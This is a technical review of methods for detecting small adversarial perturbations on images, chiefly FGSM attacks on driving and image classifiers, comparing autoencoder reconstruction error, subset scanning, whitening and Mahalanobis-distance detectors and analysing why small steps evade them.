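Hussain and Hong (2023), in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained a deep autoencoder on normal camera frames and flagged any frame it reconstructed with a mean squared error above 0.035. This detected 93% of attacked frames. The driving networks they attacked included DAVE-2, NVIDIA's steering network.

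The 93% refers to three attacks other than FGSM. Hussain and Hong adapted all three to networks that output a number, and none of them needs the network's gradient. The square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the error. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump normally start from a heavily altered image that already fools the network, then move it towards the original in small steps. If an attacker stops either of these two early, a large change remains.

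Hussain and Hong describe the attack intensity as below 0.003, which is hard to reconcile with their threshold, a mean squared error of 0.035. If the intensity is the largest change to any pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale, 0.003 is about 0.8 of a grey level. The threshold corresponds to a typical error of 0.187 per pixel value on the same scale, or 48 grey levels. If the rebuilt image stays roughly the same, a perturbation of 0.003 can raise that typical error by at most 0.003, so only frames whose mean squared error was already above about 0.034 before the attack could cross the threshold.

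A 93% detection rate would therefore require nearly all clean frames to have errors just below the threshold, or the attack to disrupt the reconstruction itself. It seems more likely that the intensity and the error are in different units, or that the final changes were much larger than 0.003. Until that is clear, the result is not good evidence that reconstruction error detects tiny perturbations.

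The names of the measures can also mislead. Hussain and Hong's "false detection rate" counts attacked frames that the detector passes as normal while the steering deviates, which most readers would call missed attacks. None of their four measures for live driving counts false alarms on clean frames, although their offline measures include precision, which depends on false alarms. They also conclude that autoencoders can detect any type of perturbation-based attack, but they tested only three attacks and some natural noise, which is too little to support that claim.

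### How detection changes with ε

Experiments on standard image sets show more clearly how detection depends on perturbation size. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports results for MagNet, a 2017 detector that relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. MagNet caught every FGSM image when the perturbation was 32 grey levels, but only about 3% at 16. In the paper's comparison of detectors, which appears to use the small photographs of CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 0.72% of FGSM images at 8 grey levels and wrongly flagged 0.77% of clean images, so it did no better than flagging images at random.

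Liu and colleagues responded by using two signals in their own detector. They use reconstruction error for large perturbations, and for small ones they measure how much the classifier's prediction changes when the rebuilt image replaces the input. An algorithm trained on clean images then flags unusual combinations of the two. The detector caught all FGSM images with perturbations of 8 and 16 grey levels, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

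Part of the improvement over MagNet comes from accepting about 13 times as many false alarms. The CIFAR-10 test also used only 100 clean images, so the 10% false-alarm rate reflects about ten images. Liu and colleagues report which signal detected the images from two other attacks, but not from FGSM at 8 grey levels. Reconstruction error alone separated PGD images at ε = 0.1 (26 grey levels) from clean ones, but it failed on a stronger attack with much smaller changes, where the prediction signal detected most of the images.

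Liu and colleagues' autoencoder also differs greatly from the one with 16 bottleneck values. Its middle layer holds about 8,200 values for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 pixel values, so it hardly compresses the image. Its average error on clean images was only 0.00051. FGSM at 8 grey levels has a mean squared change of about 0.001, twice that error, so the attack has a reasonable chance of standing out. At 2 grey levels, which they did not test, the change would be about an eighth of the clean error.

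### Subset scanning

Averaging the error over all pixels can hide a small group of unusual pixels. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) searches for such groups in either the reconstruction errors of individual pixels or the activations (unit outputs) inside the autoencoder.

The method records how strongly each unit responds to 7,000 clean images. For a new image, it gives each unit a p-value, which is roughly the share of clean images that produced at least as strong a response, so a small p-value means an unusually strong response. About 1% of the units should have p-values below 0.01 by chance, so the method looks for a larger share than that.

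If the k most unusual units all have p-values of at most α, their score is

k · ln(1/α)

The method calculates this score for every k, up to a preset limit on α, and takes the highest. In a layer of 1,000 units, about ten would have p-values below 0.01 by chance, for a score of 10 × 4.6, or 46. If 50 units fall below 0.01, the score is 230. The best group always consists of the units with the k smallest p-values for some k, so once the units are sorted by p-value, the computer has to check at most 1,000 groups instead of 2^1,000.

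Cintas and colleagues tested FGSM at ε = 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They used only attacked images that had changed the classifier's answer. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reconstruction error | 0.630 | 0.725 |
| Subset scanning of reconstruction error | 0.672 | 0.983 |
| Subset scanning of first-layer activations | 0.974 | 1.0 |

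If the clean and attacked scores were Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.63 would put their means about 0.47 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would then catch only about 3% of the attacks. At an AUROC of 0.974, under the same assumption and false-positive rate, it would catch about 66%.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of layer. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC fell from 0.974 in the first convolutional layer to 0.53 in the second and 0.35 in the second-to-last. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to score as more ordinary than clean ones. Cintas and colleagues attribute this drop to the autoencoder mapping new images onto the distribution it expects.

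Detection with the first layer also got worse when the training data contained attacked images. An iterative version of FGSM produced both the attacked images added to the Fashion-MNIST training set and those used for testing. The AUROC was 0.964 with clean training data, 0.909 when 1% of the training images were attacked, and 0.823 when 9% were.

The method did much worse on colour photographs. Cintas and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only at ε = 0.10 (26 grey levels) and above. At ε = 0.10, scanning the reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.600 and scanning the activations gave 0.755. MNIST digits have flat black backgrounds, so even a slight change there is unusual, while the texture of a photograph can hide it. Road footage is more like CIFAR-10 in this respect. The study didn't include a random-noise control, so the first-layer score may be responding to grain rather than to anything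 specific to an attack.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on German traffic signs. They trained an autoencoder on clean images, resized to 50 by 50 pixels, and attacked a classifier with FGSM at seven values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 25.5%.

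Reconstruction error detected the attacks poorly at low ε. It worked best at ε = 0.1, where it detected 93.9% of the attacked images with 94.9% precision. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false-positive rate was about 5%.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 26 grey levels, more than three times the size that most people recognized in the bird study. Martinović and colleagues chose it as their upper limit because larger perturbations often look unrealistic or are easy to detect. The autoencoder therefore did best on the largest perturbations they considered a practical threat. Their result for a classifier agrees with the overlap that Chen and colleagues found for a steering network.

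No replication of the FGSM test on steering networks seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent driving research has often looked at other attacks. *AD2* (2026), for example, tests driving systems in the CARLA simulator with acoustic interference that blurs the camera image, electromagnetic interference that distorts it, and digital perturbations that add ghost objects. Its detector outperformed the baselines, but the blur and interference attacks are very different from a change of one or two grey levels.

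### When two studies disagree

The published results look less contradictory once the attacks and sizes are side by side:

| Study | Images | Attack | Size in grey levels | Result for reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | road footage | FGSM | not stated | heavy overlap |
| Hussain and Hong | driving frames | square, boundary, HopSkipJump | 0.8 if 0.003 is on the 0 to 1 scale | 93% detected |
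| Liu and colleagues, on MagNet | apparently CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 8 | 0.72% detected, 0.77% false positives |
| Cintas and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 2.6 | AUROC 0.63 |
| Martinović and colleagues | traffic signs | FGSM | 26 if 0.1 is on the 0 to 1 scale | 93.9% detected |

How well a score detects one attack is a poor guide to how well it detects another. On Fashion-MNIST, mean reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.935 for HopSkipJump but only 0.630 for FGSM. On MNIST, it did worse on HopSkipJump (0.619) than on FGSM (0.725). The choice of attack alone could therefore account for much of the disagreement between the two driving studies.

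The size of the change matters just as much, and it is better to measure it on the saved images than to take it from the attack's settings. For FGSM, ε² can be compared with the average reconstruction error on clean images if both use the same pixel scale. If ε² is far smaller, a high detection rate needs an explanation, such as very uniform clean images or an autoencoder that responds strongly to the perturbation. Simulated roads may well be more uniform than real ones, which would make any change easier to detect.

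The false-positive rate has to come from clean images that the autoencoder did not train on, so its definition is worth checking. It also helps to know whether the attacked images changed the model's output, and whether the detector used reconstruction error alone or combined it with another signal. If these details are missing but the code is available, rerunning it with FGSM and random-sign perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels would answer most of these questions.

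## Why clean and attacked images get the same reconstruction error

Chen and colleagues plotted histograms for clean and FGSM-attacked road images, and the two overlapped heavily. They overlap because a small FGSM step adds roughly ε² to an image's mean squared error, which is much less than the variation in error among ordinary clean images.

### What an FGSM step adds to the error

Let eᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ be the residual at pixel value i, the part of that value that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The reconstruction error r(x) is the mean of the squared residuals.

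The calculation is simplest for a linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, build on the known result that a fully trained linear autoencoder produces the same reconstructions as principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in pixel space along which the training images vary most. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that accounts for most of the remaining variation. A linear autoencoder with 16 bottleneck values subtracts the average training image, keeps the part of the result that lies along the first 16 components, and leaves the rest as the residual.

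The autoencoder splits a perturbation δ in the same way. The part along the 16 components reappears in the rebuilt image, so it cancels out of the residual. The remaining part, u, adds to the residual, and the error changes by

r(x + δ) − r(x) = (2/d) · Σ eᵢδᵢ + (1/d) · Σ uᵢ²

The first sum can use δᵢ in place of uᵢ because the residual is at right angles to every component that the autoencoder keeps.

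The second term is at most ε², because the length of u is at most that of δ and every entry of δ is ε or −ε. The autoencoder keeps only 16 of 9,600 directions, so it reproduces only about 0.2% of the squared length of a random pattern of signs, and the term is almost exactly ε².

The first term, the cross term, depends on whether the signs of the perturbation match the signs of the residual. If they are unrelated, positive and negative products mostly cancel. The cross term then averages zero and has a typical size of

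2ε · rms(e) / √d

where rms(e) is the root mean square of the residual. If every sign matches, the cross term reaches its maximum of 2ε · mean|e|.

### From ε to a detection rate

Suppose clean images have an average error of 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across images. The typical residual is then 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 grey levels. If the attack adds only ε² to the error, clean and attacked images are separated by ε²/0.001 standard deviations.

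The separation gives an AUROC if the clean and attacked scores are Gaussian with the same spread. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one is then also Gaussian. Its mean is the separation and its standard deviation is √2, both measured in standard deviations of the clean scores. The probability that the difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(z), the normal cumulative distribution, is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so the detection rate is Φ(separation − 2.33).

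| ε | Grey levels | Separation from ε² alone | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Separation if every sign matched the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.33 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.2% | 0.69 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% | 3.5 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 3.9 | 0.997 | 95% | 9.0 |
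| 0.1 | 25.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 18 |

*Illustrative values, for a mean clean error of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The last column assumes Gaussian residuals, for which mean|e| is about 0.04.*

When the perturbation is only one or two grey levels, the detector flags attacked images barely more often than clean ones. The separation reaches 1 when ε equals the square root of the standard deviation of the clean errors, here √0.001, which is about 0.032 or eight grey levels. The histograms of clean and attacked errors start to separate around that value. Because the separation grows with ε², doubling ε to 16 grey levels quadruples it, and little overlap remains. A tester can therefore estimate the ε at which an autoencoder will start to detect attacks from the errors of held-out clean images alone, without computing any attacks.

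The 9% detection rate in the table may be too high. Reconstruction errors can't fall below zero, and a few very detailed scenes often give the distribution a long upper tail, which raises the threshold. If the clean errors were log-normal (meaning their logarithms are Gaussian) with the same mean and standard deviation, the detection rate at 8/255 would be about 3%.

Published results fit the calculation only roughly. The traffic-sign autoencoder that caught 93.9% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 had a false-positive rate of about 5%, which corresponds to a separation of 3.2 and a clean standard deviation of about 0.003. With those values, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 9% at ε = 0.03, consistent with the poor detection at low ε in that experiment. MagNet's detection rose more steeply than the formula predicts. It caught about 3% of FGSM images at 16 grey levels and all of them at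 32. If its false-positive rate was 1%, the formula predicts about 30% at 32 grey levels, because doubling the perturbation quadruples the separation.

Higher resolution makes the problem worse, because the output shift tends to grow with √d while the mean squared change stays at ε². Doubling an image's width and height may let an attacker get the same output shift with half the ε, which would cut the separation to a quarter.

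### When the signs match the residual

The cross term is usually too small to help. At ε = 8/255, its typical size is about 0.00003 when the signs are unrelated, compared with 0.00098 for the ε² term. At ε = 0.001, the two terms are about equal, but both are a thousand times smaller than the spread of the clean errors.

A slight tendency for the signs to match would matter more at small ε, because the cross term grows with ε while the other term grows with ε². If 55% of the signs matched instead of 50%, regardless of the size of the residual, the average cross term would be a tenth of its maximum. That would add about 0.06 to the separation at 2/255, doubling it, but would increase the separation by only a quarter at 8/255. Neither increase would make the detector useful.

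FGSM takes its signs from the perception network's gradient, and there is no obvious reason for them to match the signs of the autoencoder's residual. The gradient and the residual may both be large along the edge of a lane, but they increase the cross term only at pixels where their signs match. Counting how often the signs match on a few hundred images is an easy way to check this. A match rate below 50% would make the cross term negative, and at small ε an attacked image could score lower than its original.

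The formula gives another reason to doubt the 93% detection rate that Hussain and Hong report in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. If their attack intensity of 0.003 is ε, ε² is only about one four-thousandth of their threshold.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most autoencoders in use are nonlinear, so the ε² limit is not guaranteed. A small perturbation δ changes the rebuilt image by about Jδ, where J is the autoencoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The residual therefore changes by about δ − Jδ.

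If the perturbation doesn't affect the autoencoder's output, Jδ is zero and the error rises by about ε², apart from the cross term. If the autoencoder copies the perturbation into the rebuilt image, which is easier with a wide bottleneck, Jδ equals δ and the error doesn't change. The autoencoder may also magnify the perturbation, making Jδ longer than δ and throwing the rebuilt image off by much more than ε. The error can then rise well above the linear limit. This might explain MagNet's steep improvement, although a narrow distribution of clean errors could also explain it.

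Autoencoders can magnify small changes. In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) searched within a fixed ε for perturbations that moved the bottleneck values as far as possible, and expected the altered images to have a high reconstruction error. But FGSM perturbations are designed to disrupt the perception network and may have little effect on the autoencoder.

Salehi and colleagues used those perturbed images to train a more stable autoencoder. It learns to reconstruct the clean original from a perturbed image and to keep the bottleneck values of the two images close. To the extent that this succeeds, an attack doesn't change the reconstruction, so the error again rises by about ε². This stability can help an autoencoder recognize unfamiliar objects, but it also removes the change in the reconstruction that would have exposed a small perturbation.

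A tester can compare an autoencoder's average measured rise in error with ε². A much larger rise means that the autoencoder magnifies the attack, and a much smaller rise suggests that the autoencoder copies the attack or that the cross term is negative.

### Clean scenes differ widely

The standard deviation in the denominator comes mostly from differences between scenes. An autoencoder can rebuild an empty road under a clear sky from 16 numbers more accurately than a road under trees, with leaves and broken shadows. Suppose the empty road has an error of 0.001 and the road under trees has an error of 0.004. FGSM at 8/255 raises the empty road's error to about 0.002, which is half the error of the unattacked road under trees.

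With unrelated signs, an image's error at 8/255 rises by 0.00098, give or take about 3%. The rise varies so little because averaging over 9,600 pixel values cancels most of the random variation, but averaging does not reduce the differences between scenes.

A detector could estimate the normal error for each scene, for example from its amount of fine detail, and score only the error above that estimate. If this reduced the standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.0001, the separation at 2/255 would rise from 0.06 to 0.6. But FGSM also adds fine detail, so the estimate would have to use a property that the attack doesn't change.

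### Autoencoders that rebuild unfamiliar images

Autoencoders can sometimes accurately reconstruct images unlike their training data. Salehi and colleagues show that a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove added noise, rebuilt the digit 1 perfectly after training only on the handwritten digit 8. They explain that training doesn't constrain how an autoencoder handles unfamiliar inputs, and that the bottleneck may capture low-level features shared by many kinds of image. Their own version turned the 1 into something like an 8, which produces the large error that a novelty detector needs.

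Bouman and Heskes show that the failure can be much more extreme. A linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds any point in its subspace, however far it is from the training data. For example, if all training points lie on the line y = x with both coordinates between 0 and 1, an autoencoder that has learned this line also rebuilds (1000, 1000) without error.

Autoencoders with rectified linear units can behave the same way. As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional datasets and found areas of nearly perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, largely prevented this, but an autoencoder trained on two separate clusters still had an area of low error between them.

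They also tested a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST digits. Its bottleneck had only two values, so it couldn't simply copy its input. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded a pair of bottleneck values away from those of the training images. The resulting image shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. These errors can't be means on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, so only their ratio is informative. When they trained on the digits 0 and 1, an image that blended the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error of any training image was 1.61.

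Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a camera would produce such an image. The effect depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and in some runs the low-error areas disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One apparent failure turned out to be an unusual but genuine diagonal 1. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching any trained autoencoder for such images. A grid search is enough when the bottleneck has two values, and they suggest projected gradient descent when it has more.

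This generalization is probably a minor cause of missed attacks when the FGSM step is small and the bottleneck is narrow. The linear autoencoder with 16 components leaves nearly all of a random perturbation in the residual, yet its novelty score still misses the attack. Generalization matters more for images from other environments and for autoencoders with bottlenecks wide enough to reproduce the perturbation.

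### Pixels that matter to the task

Mean squared error weights every pixel equally, so an FGSM pattern and a random-sign pattern of the same ε raise it by nearly the same amount, even though the FGSM pattern may shift the steering angle 78 times as far. A threshold low enough to flag the attack would also flag the harmless random noise.

Chen and colleagues point out that scores based on similarity to the training images can also underestimate how well the network could handle a held-out image.

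Reweighting the pixels by their importance to the task removes some irrelevant variation, which is one reason to use saliency maps. Ordinary roads still vary in the parts that matter, so detection still depends on how large the shift is compared with the spread of the clean scores.

### An unusual direction but a small step

Many researchers describe natural images as lying near a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. On this view, adversarial perturbations point away from the surface, so it seems an autoencoder should detect them easily.

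There is good evidence that FGSM perturbations point mostly off the data manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained classifiers on artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. For circles in a plane, 88% of FGSM perturbations were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle, compared with about 11% expected for random directions. (This version of FGSM presumably kept more than the gradient's signs, which alone allow only four directions in a plane.) In spaces with up to 500 directions leading off the manifold, nearly all perturbations were still within 20 degrees of a right angle.

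For real images, researchers first have to approximate the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) used a strongly compressing autoencoder for this, then split iterative adversarial perturbations into a part along the approximate manifold and a part pointing off it. In an attack on a handwritten 8, the part along the manifold was small and made visual sense because it began to open the loops to turn the 8 into a 2. The part pointing off the manifold was larger and hard to interpret. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) used principal components instead and found that the top ones contribute very little to adversarial perturbations.

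In high-dimensional spaces, almost any perturbation points off the manifold, so this property doesn't distinguish FGSM from noise. For example, a random pattern added to the 9,600-dimensional road image makes an angle of only about 2 degrees with the subspace that a 16-component autoencoder discards.

The step is also short compared with the distance at which clean images already lie from the autoencoder's approximation. In the illustrative example, a typical clean road image is 0.05 × 98, or 4.9, from its rebuilt version. FGSM at 2/255 moves it by 0.77. If the whole step points off the subspace and is at right angles to the existing residual, Pythagoras gives a new distance of

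√(4.90² + 0.77²) ≈ 4.96

The image is only 1.2% further away. Its distance of 4.96 is ordinary, since clean images within one standard deviation of the mean have errors between 3.8 and 5.8.

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*. They use reconstruction error to measure how far an image moves off the manifold, and the size of the bottleneck vector to measure how far it moves within the distribution on the manifold. As they increased ε, the attacked images' reconstruction error changed more than the size of their bottleneck vectors. The two measures have different units, so the plots alone don't show which movement is greater, but reconstruction error was also much more useful for detecting the attacks. They still consider attacks usually difficult to detect from the input pixels because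 the change is so small, so they fit their autoencoders to the classifier's hidden layers, where the perturbation can grow.

### Weighting the directions where clean images barely vary

Reconstruction error reduces thousands of numbers to one average. Combining those numbers differently may separate clean and attacked images even when their averages overlap.

Suppose that clean images have a standard deviation of 0.05 along one principal component and 0.001 along another. A random-sign perturbation typically moves an image by about ε along any single direction. At ε = 2/255, or about 0.008, the move is 0.16 standard deviations along the first component but nearly 8 along the second. Mean squared error adds the squared amounts without adjusting for each component's standard deviation. When squared, the ordinary variation along the first component is 2,500 times larger than along the second,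 so it hides the unusual value along the second. Whitening puts the components on the same scale by dividing each coefficient (the image's position along a component) by its standard deviation in the training data.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector whitens the image, keeps only the coefficients of the components with the least variation, and uses the variance of those coefficients as the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coefficients, and the detector uses those from the 2,500th onward.

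The experiments tested FGSM with a step of ten grey levels on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. Each attack targeted a random wrong class, and the results include only attacks that gave that class a probability above 50%. The AUROC was 100% on all three datasets, and every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations from the clean mean. With an iterative attack, the AUROC was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The illustrative reconstruction error would have a separation of only about 1.5 for a ten-level FGSM step, so the choice of weighting matters a great deal.

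The comparison included only attacked and clean images, so it doesn't show that the score responds to anything specific to FGSM. Random noise of the same size would also stand out along components where clean images hardly vary. Ten grey levels is slightly more than the eight that most people recognized in the bird study.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives a simpler explanation for the MNIST result. Almost every digit has a border of completely black pixels, so the last 74 components, which are concentrated there, contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Any attack that slightly brightens the border gets an enormous score. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the FGSM digits were more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean mean. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border black.

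On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. They used their own iterative attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a chosen wrong class, and left out FGSM because it is weaker. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an average size of 0.169 for their attacks on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. FGSM at ten grey levels has a Euclidean size of about 2.2, 13 times as large if both use a pixel range of width 1. The two CIFAR-10 results are therefore compatible, because the principal-component test detects a large FGSM step but misses a much smaller optimized change. FGSM at one grey level has a size of 0.22, close to that of the undetected attack, so the perfect score at ten grey levels is weak evidence that the test would detect FGSM at one or two.

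Real cameras also make small steps harder to detect. Rounding to 8 bits alone adds about 0.3 grey levels of error along every direction, and sensor noise and compression usually add more. The amount varies with light and scene, so a score based on the least variable components still has to distinguish an attack from an unusually noisy clean image. It may also miss part of the attack, because *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* found that individual middle components contribute more than the others, including the least variable ones.

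An attacker who knows about the test can avoid it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to make iterative attacks that kept the scores normal, but failed for 92% of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, which they took as a sign that the test was hard to evade. Carlini and Wagner succeeded by perturbing only the first principal components and leaving the later ones unchanged. On MNIST, attacking a classifier that sees only the first 25 components needed a change almost three times as large as attacking the same kind of classifier with all 784, but an ordinary convolutional network without that restriction was even harder to attack.

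*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) instead alters the least variable components of the incoming image and raises an alarm if the classifier's label changes. This relies on the assumption that a clean image is usually far enough from a decision boundary to keep its label. Because the detector tests the prediction, it no longer depends on the attacked image having unusual pixel values.

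## Scoring the network's internal features

A small FGSM step is hard to detect in the pixels but may be easier to detect inside the perception network, because some internal values must change for the output to change. Some detectors that score these internal features have reached nearly 100% AUROC on FGSM images, but a 2026 detector flagged attacked images hardly more often than clean ones.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

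A layer's Lipschitz constant caps how much the layer can stretch a difference. If a layer h has the constant L, then for any two inputs a and b

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖

The constants of successive layers multiply, so five layers that can each double a difference can together increase it up to 32-fold (2⁵). Wójcik and colleagues argue that the constants exceed 1 in practice, so a change that is hard to see in the pixels can become large in the last layers.

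The product is only an upper limit, reached only if the difference leaving each layer lies along the direction the next layer stretches most. Random noise rarely lines up this way, so it should grow less than an FGSM step of the same size.

An attack becomes easier to detect only where the shift it causes in the features grows faster than the ordinary differences between clean images. A layer that doubles its inputs, for example, doubles the attack's shift but also doubles the spread of the clean features, so the shift stays the same size relative to the spread.

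Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this growth directly in *A Few Large Shifts*. They compared clean images with altered copies and computed the mean squared change per feature at each stage of the network, then divided each stage's change by the previous stage's to get a growth ratio. They used random crops, horizontal flips and random noise to set the normal range for each ratio, with an upper limit three standard deviations above the mean.

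Across four classifiers and three image sets, at least one ratio exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images (94% for FGSM alone) but only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest ratio made up 70% of the total on average, so most of the growth happened in a single step. That step was most often the last one on CIFAR-10, from the final features to the class scores, and the first one in two networks trained on ImageNet, so no single layer is always the best to watch.

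A detector in use has no clean copy of the attacked image, so it can't compute these ratios and has to compare the image's features with those of clean images in general.

### Why attacked features can look normal

A successful attack moves a classifier's features towards values that produce another class. If it moves the features of a cat picture far enough, they end up where the features of dog pictures normally lie. A score that only measures how unusual the features are will then miss the attack.

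Steering networks have the same problem. The network Chen and colleagues used has ten units in its last hidden layer. An attack that changes the steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees may give those units the values they normally have on a sharp bend, and almost any angle is normal on some road. The earlier layers may still represent a straight road, so the best evidence of an attack could be a mismatch between layers.

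A detector can detect part of this mismatch by modelling normal features separately for each predicted class. Suppose a feature averages 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. An attack moves a cat's value from 0 to 7, and the network predicts "dog". A single model fitted to equal numbers of cats and dogs has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, so 7 is an ordinary value. In a model of dogs alone, 7 is three standard deviations below the mean. If the attack moves the value to 10, neither model detects it.

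A steering network has no classes, but a tester could group clean images by predicted angle, for example in five-degree steps. Most driving data contains few sharp bends, so the groups for large angles would be small. The detectors described below have been tried on classifiers, so it is unclear how well this grouping would work.

Detectors also lose information when they summarize a layer. A layer can have thousands of values, and an average over all of them hides increases and decreases that cancel each other out.

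### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest one. They compute a mean feature vector μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. For an image with feature vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

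D²_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The novelty score is the smallest D²_c over all classes.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which clean features barely vary, much as whitening does for pixels. Take two features that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. D² is about 1.05 if both are 1 above their means, but 20 if one is 1 above and the other is 1 below. The straight-line distance from the mean is the same in both cases.

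*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* explains the shared matrix: most classes have too few examples to estimate their own.

According to that 2022 paper, the layer just before the class scores is a common choice for z. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, but the last hidden layer of one network that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features. A covariance matrix of those features estimated from one class's 500 images has zero variance in some directions, so it has no inverse.

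The full detector averages each feature map over the whole image and scores the output of every block of layers. Before scoring, it adds a small FGSM-like step that moves the image closer to the nearest class, which tends to separate normal and abnormal images further. It then combines the layer scores in a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues set the weights by training a logistic regression on clean, noisy and attacked images, using 10% of the test images for training and the rest for evaluation.

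They tested two common classifier designs, DenseNet and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The AUROC for FGSM was between 99.6% and 99.9% for all six combinations of design and dataset. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack was harder to detect, with AUROCs from 87% to 97%.

The FGSM steps were probably large. Lee and colleagues report average sizes of 0.21 for DenseNet and 0.25 for ResNet but don't state the pixel scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, these would be 54 and 64 grey levels. But the sizes differ between the networks and not between the image sets, which suggests that they are the same step in two slightly different normalized units. With a pixel standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25, both would be about 0.05, or 13 grey levels.

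On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the harder attack's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.05 in the same units, about a quarter of the FGSM step. It still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, while FGSM reduced it to 20%.

### Autoencoders for hidden layers

Wójcik and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate autoencoder on the features that clean images produce at the end of each block. Each encoder has three convolutional layers and a bottleneck of 64 values, and training keeps the distribution of those values close to a chosen one.

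The detector has two versions. The first trains a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two groups, on the bottleneck values of clean and attacked images. The second does not train on attacked images. It uses only the reconstruction error and the length of the bottleneck vector from each autoencoder, and passes them to an isolation forest, which splits clean data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits isolate it.

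The networks, image sets and values of ε were the same as in the Mahalanobis experiments. The AUROCs for FGSM were:

| Network and images | Mahalanobis, trained on attacks | Autoencoders, trained on attacks | Autoencoders, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 100.00% | 78.38% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.86% | 100.00% | 97.95% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.85% | 99.98% | 96.50% |
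| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 99.98% | 97.24% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.77% | 100.00% | 95.59% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.62% | 99.81% | 98.90% |

If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, the lowest AUROC in the last column would correspond to a detection rate of about 11% at a 1% false-positive rate, and the highest to about 82%.

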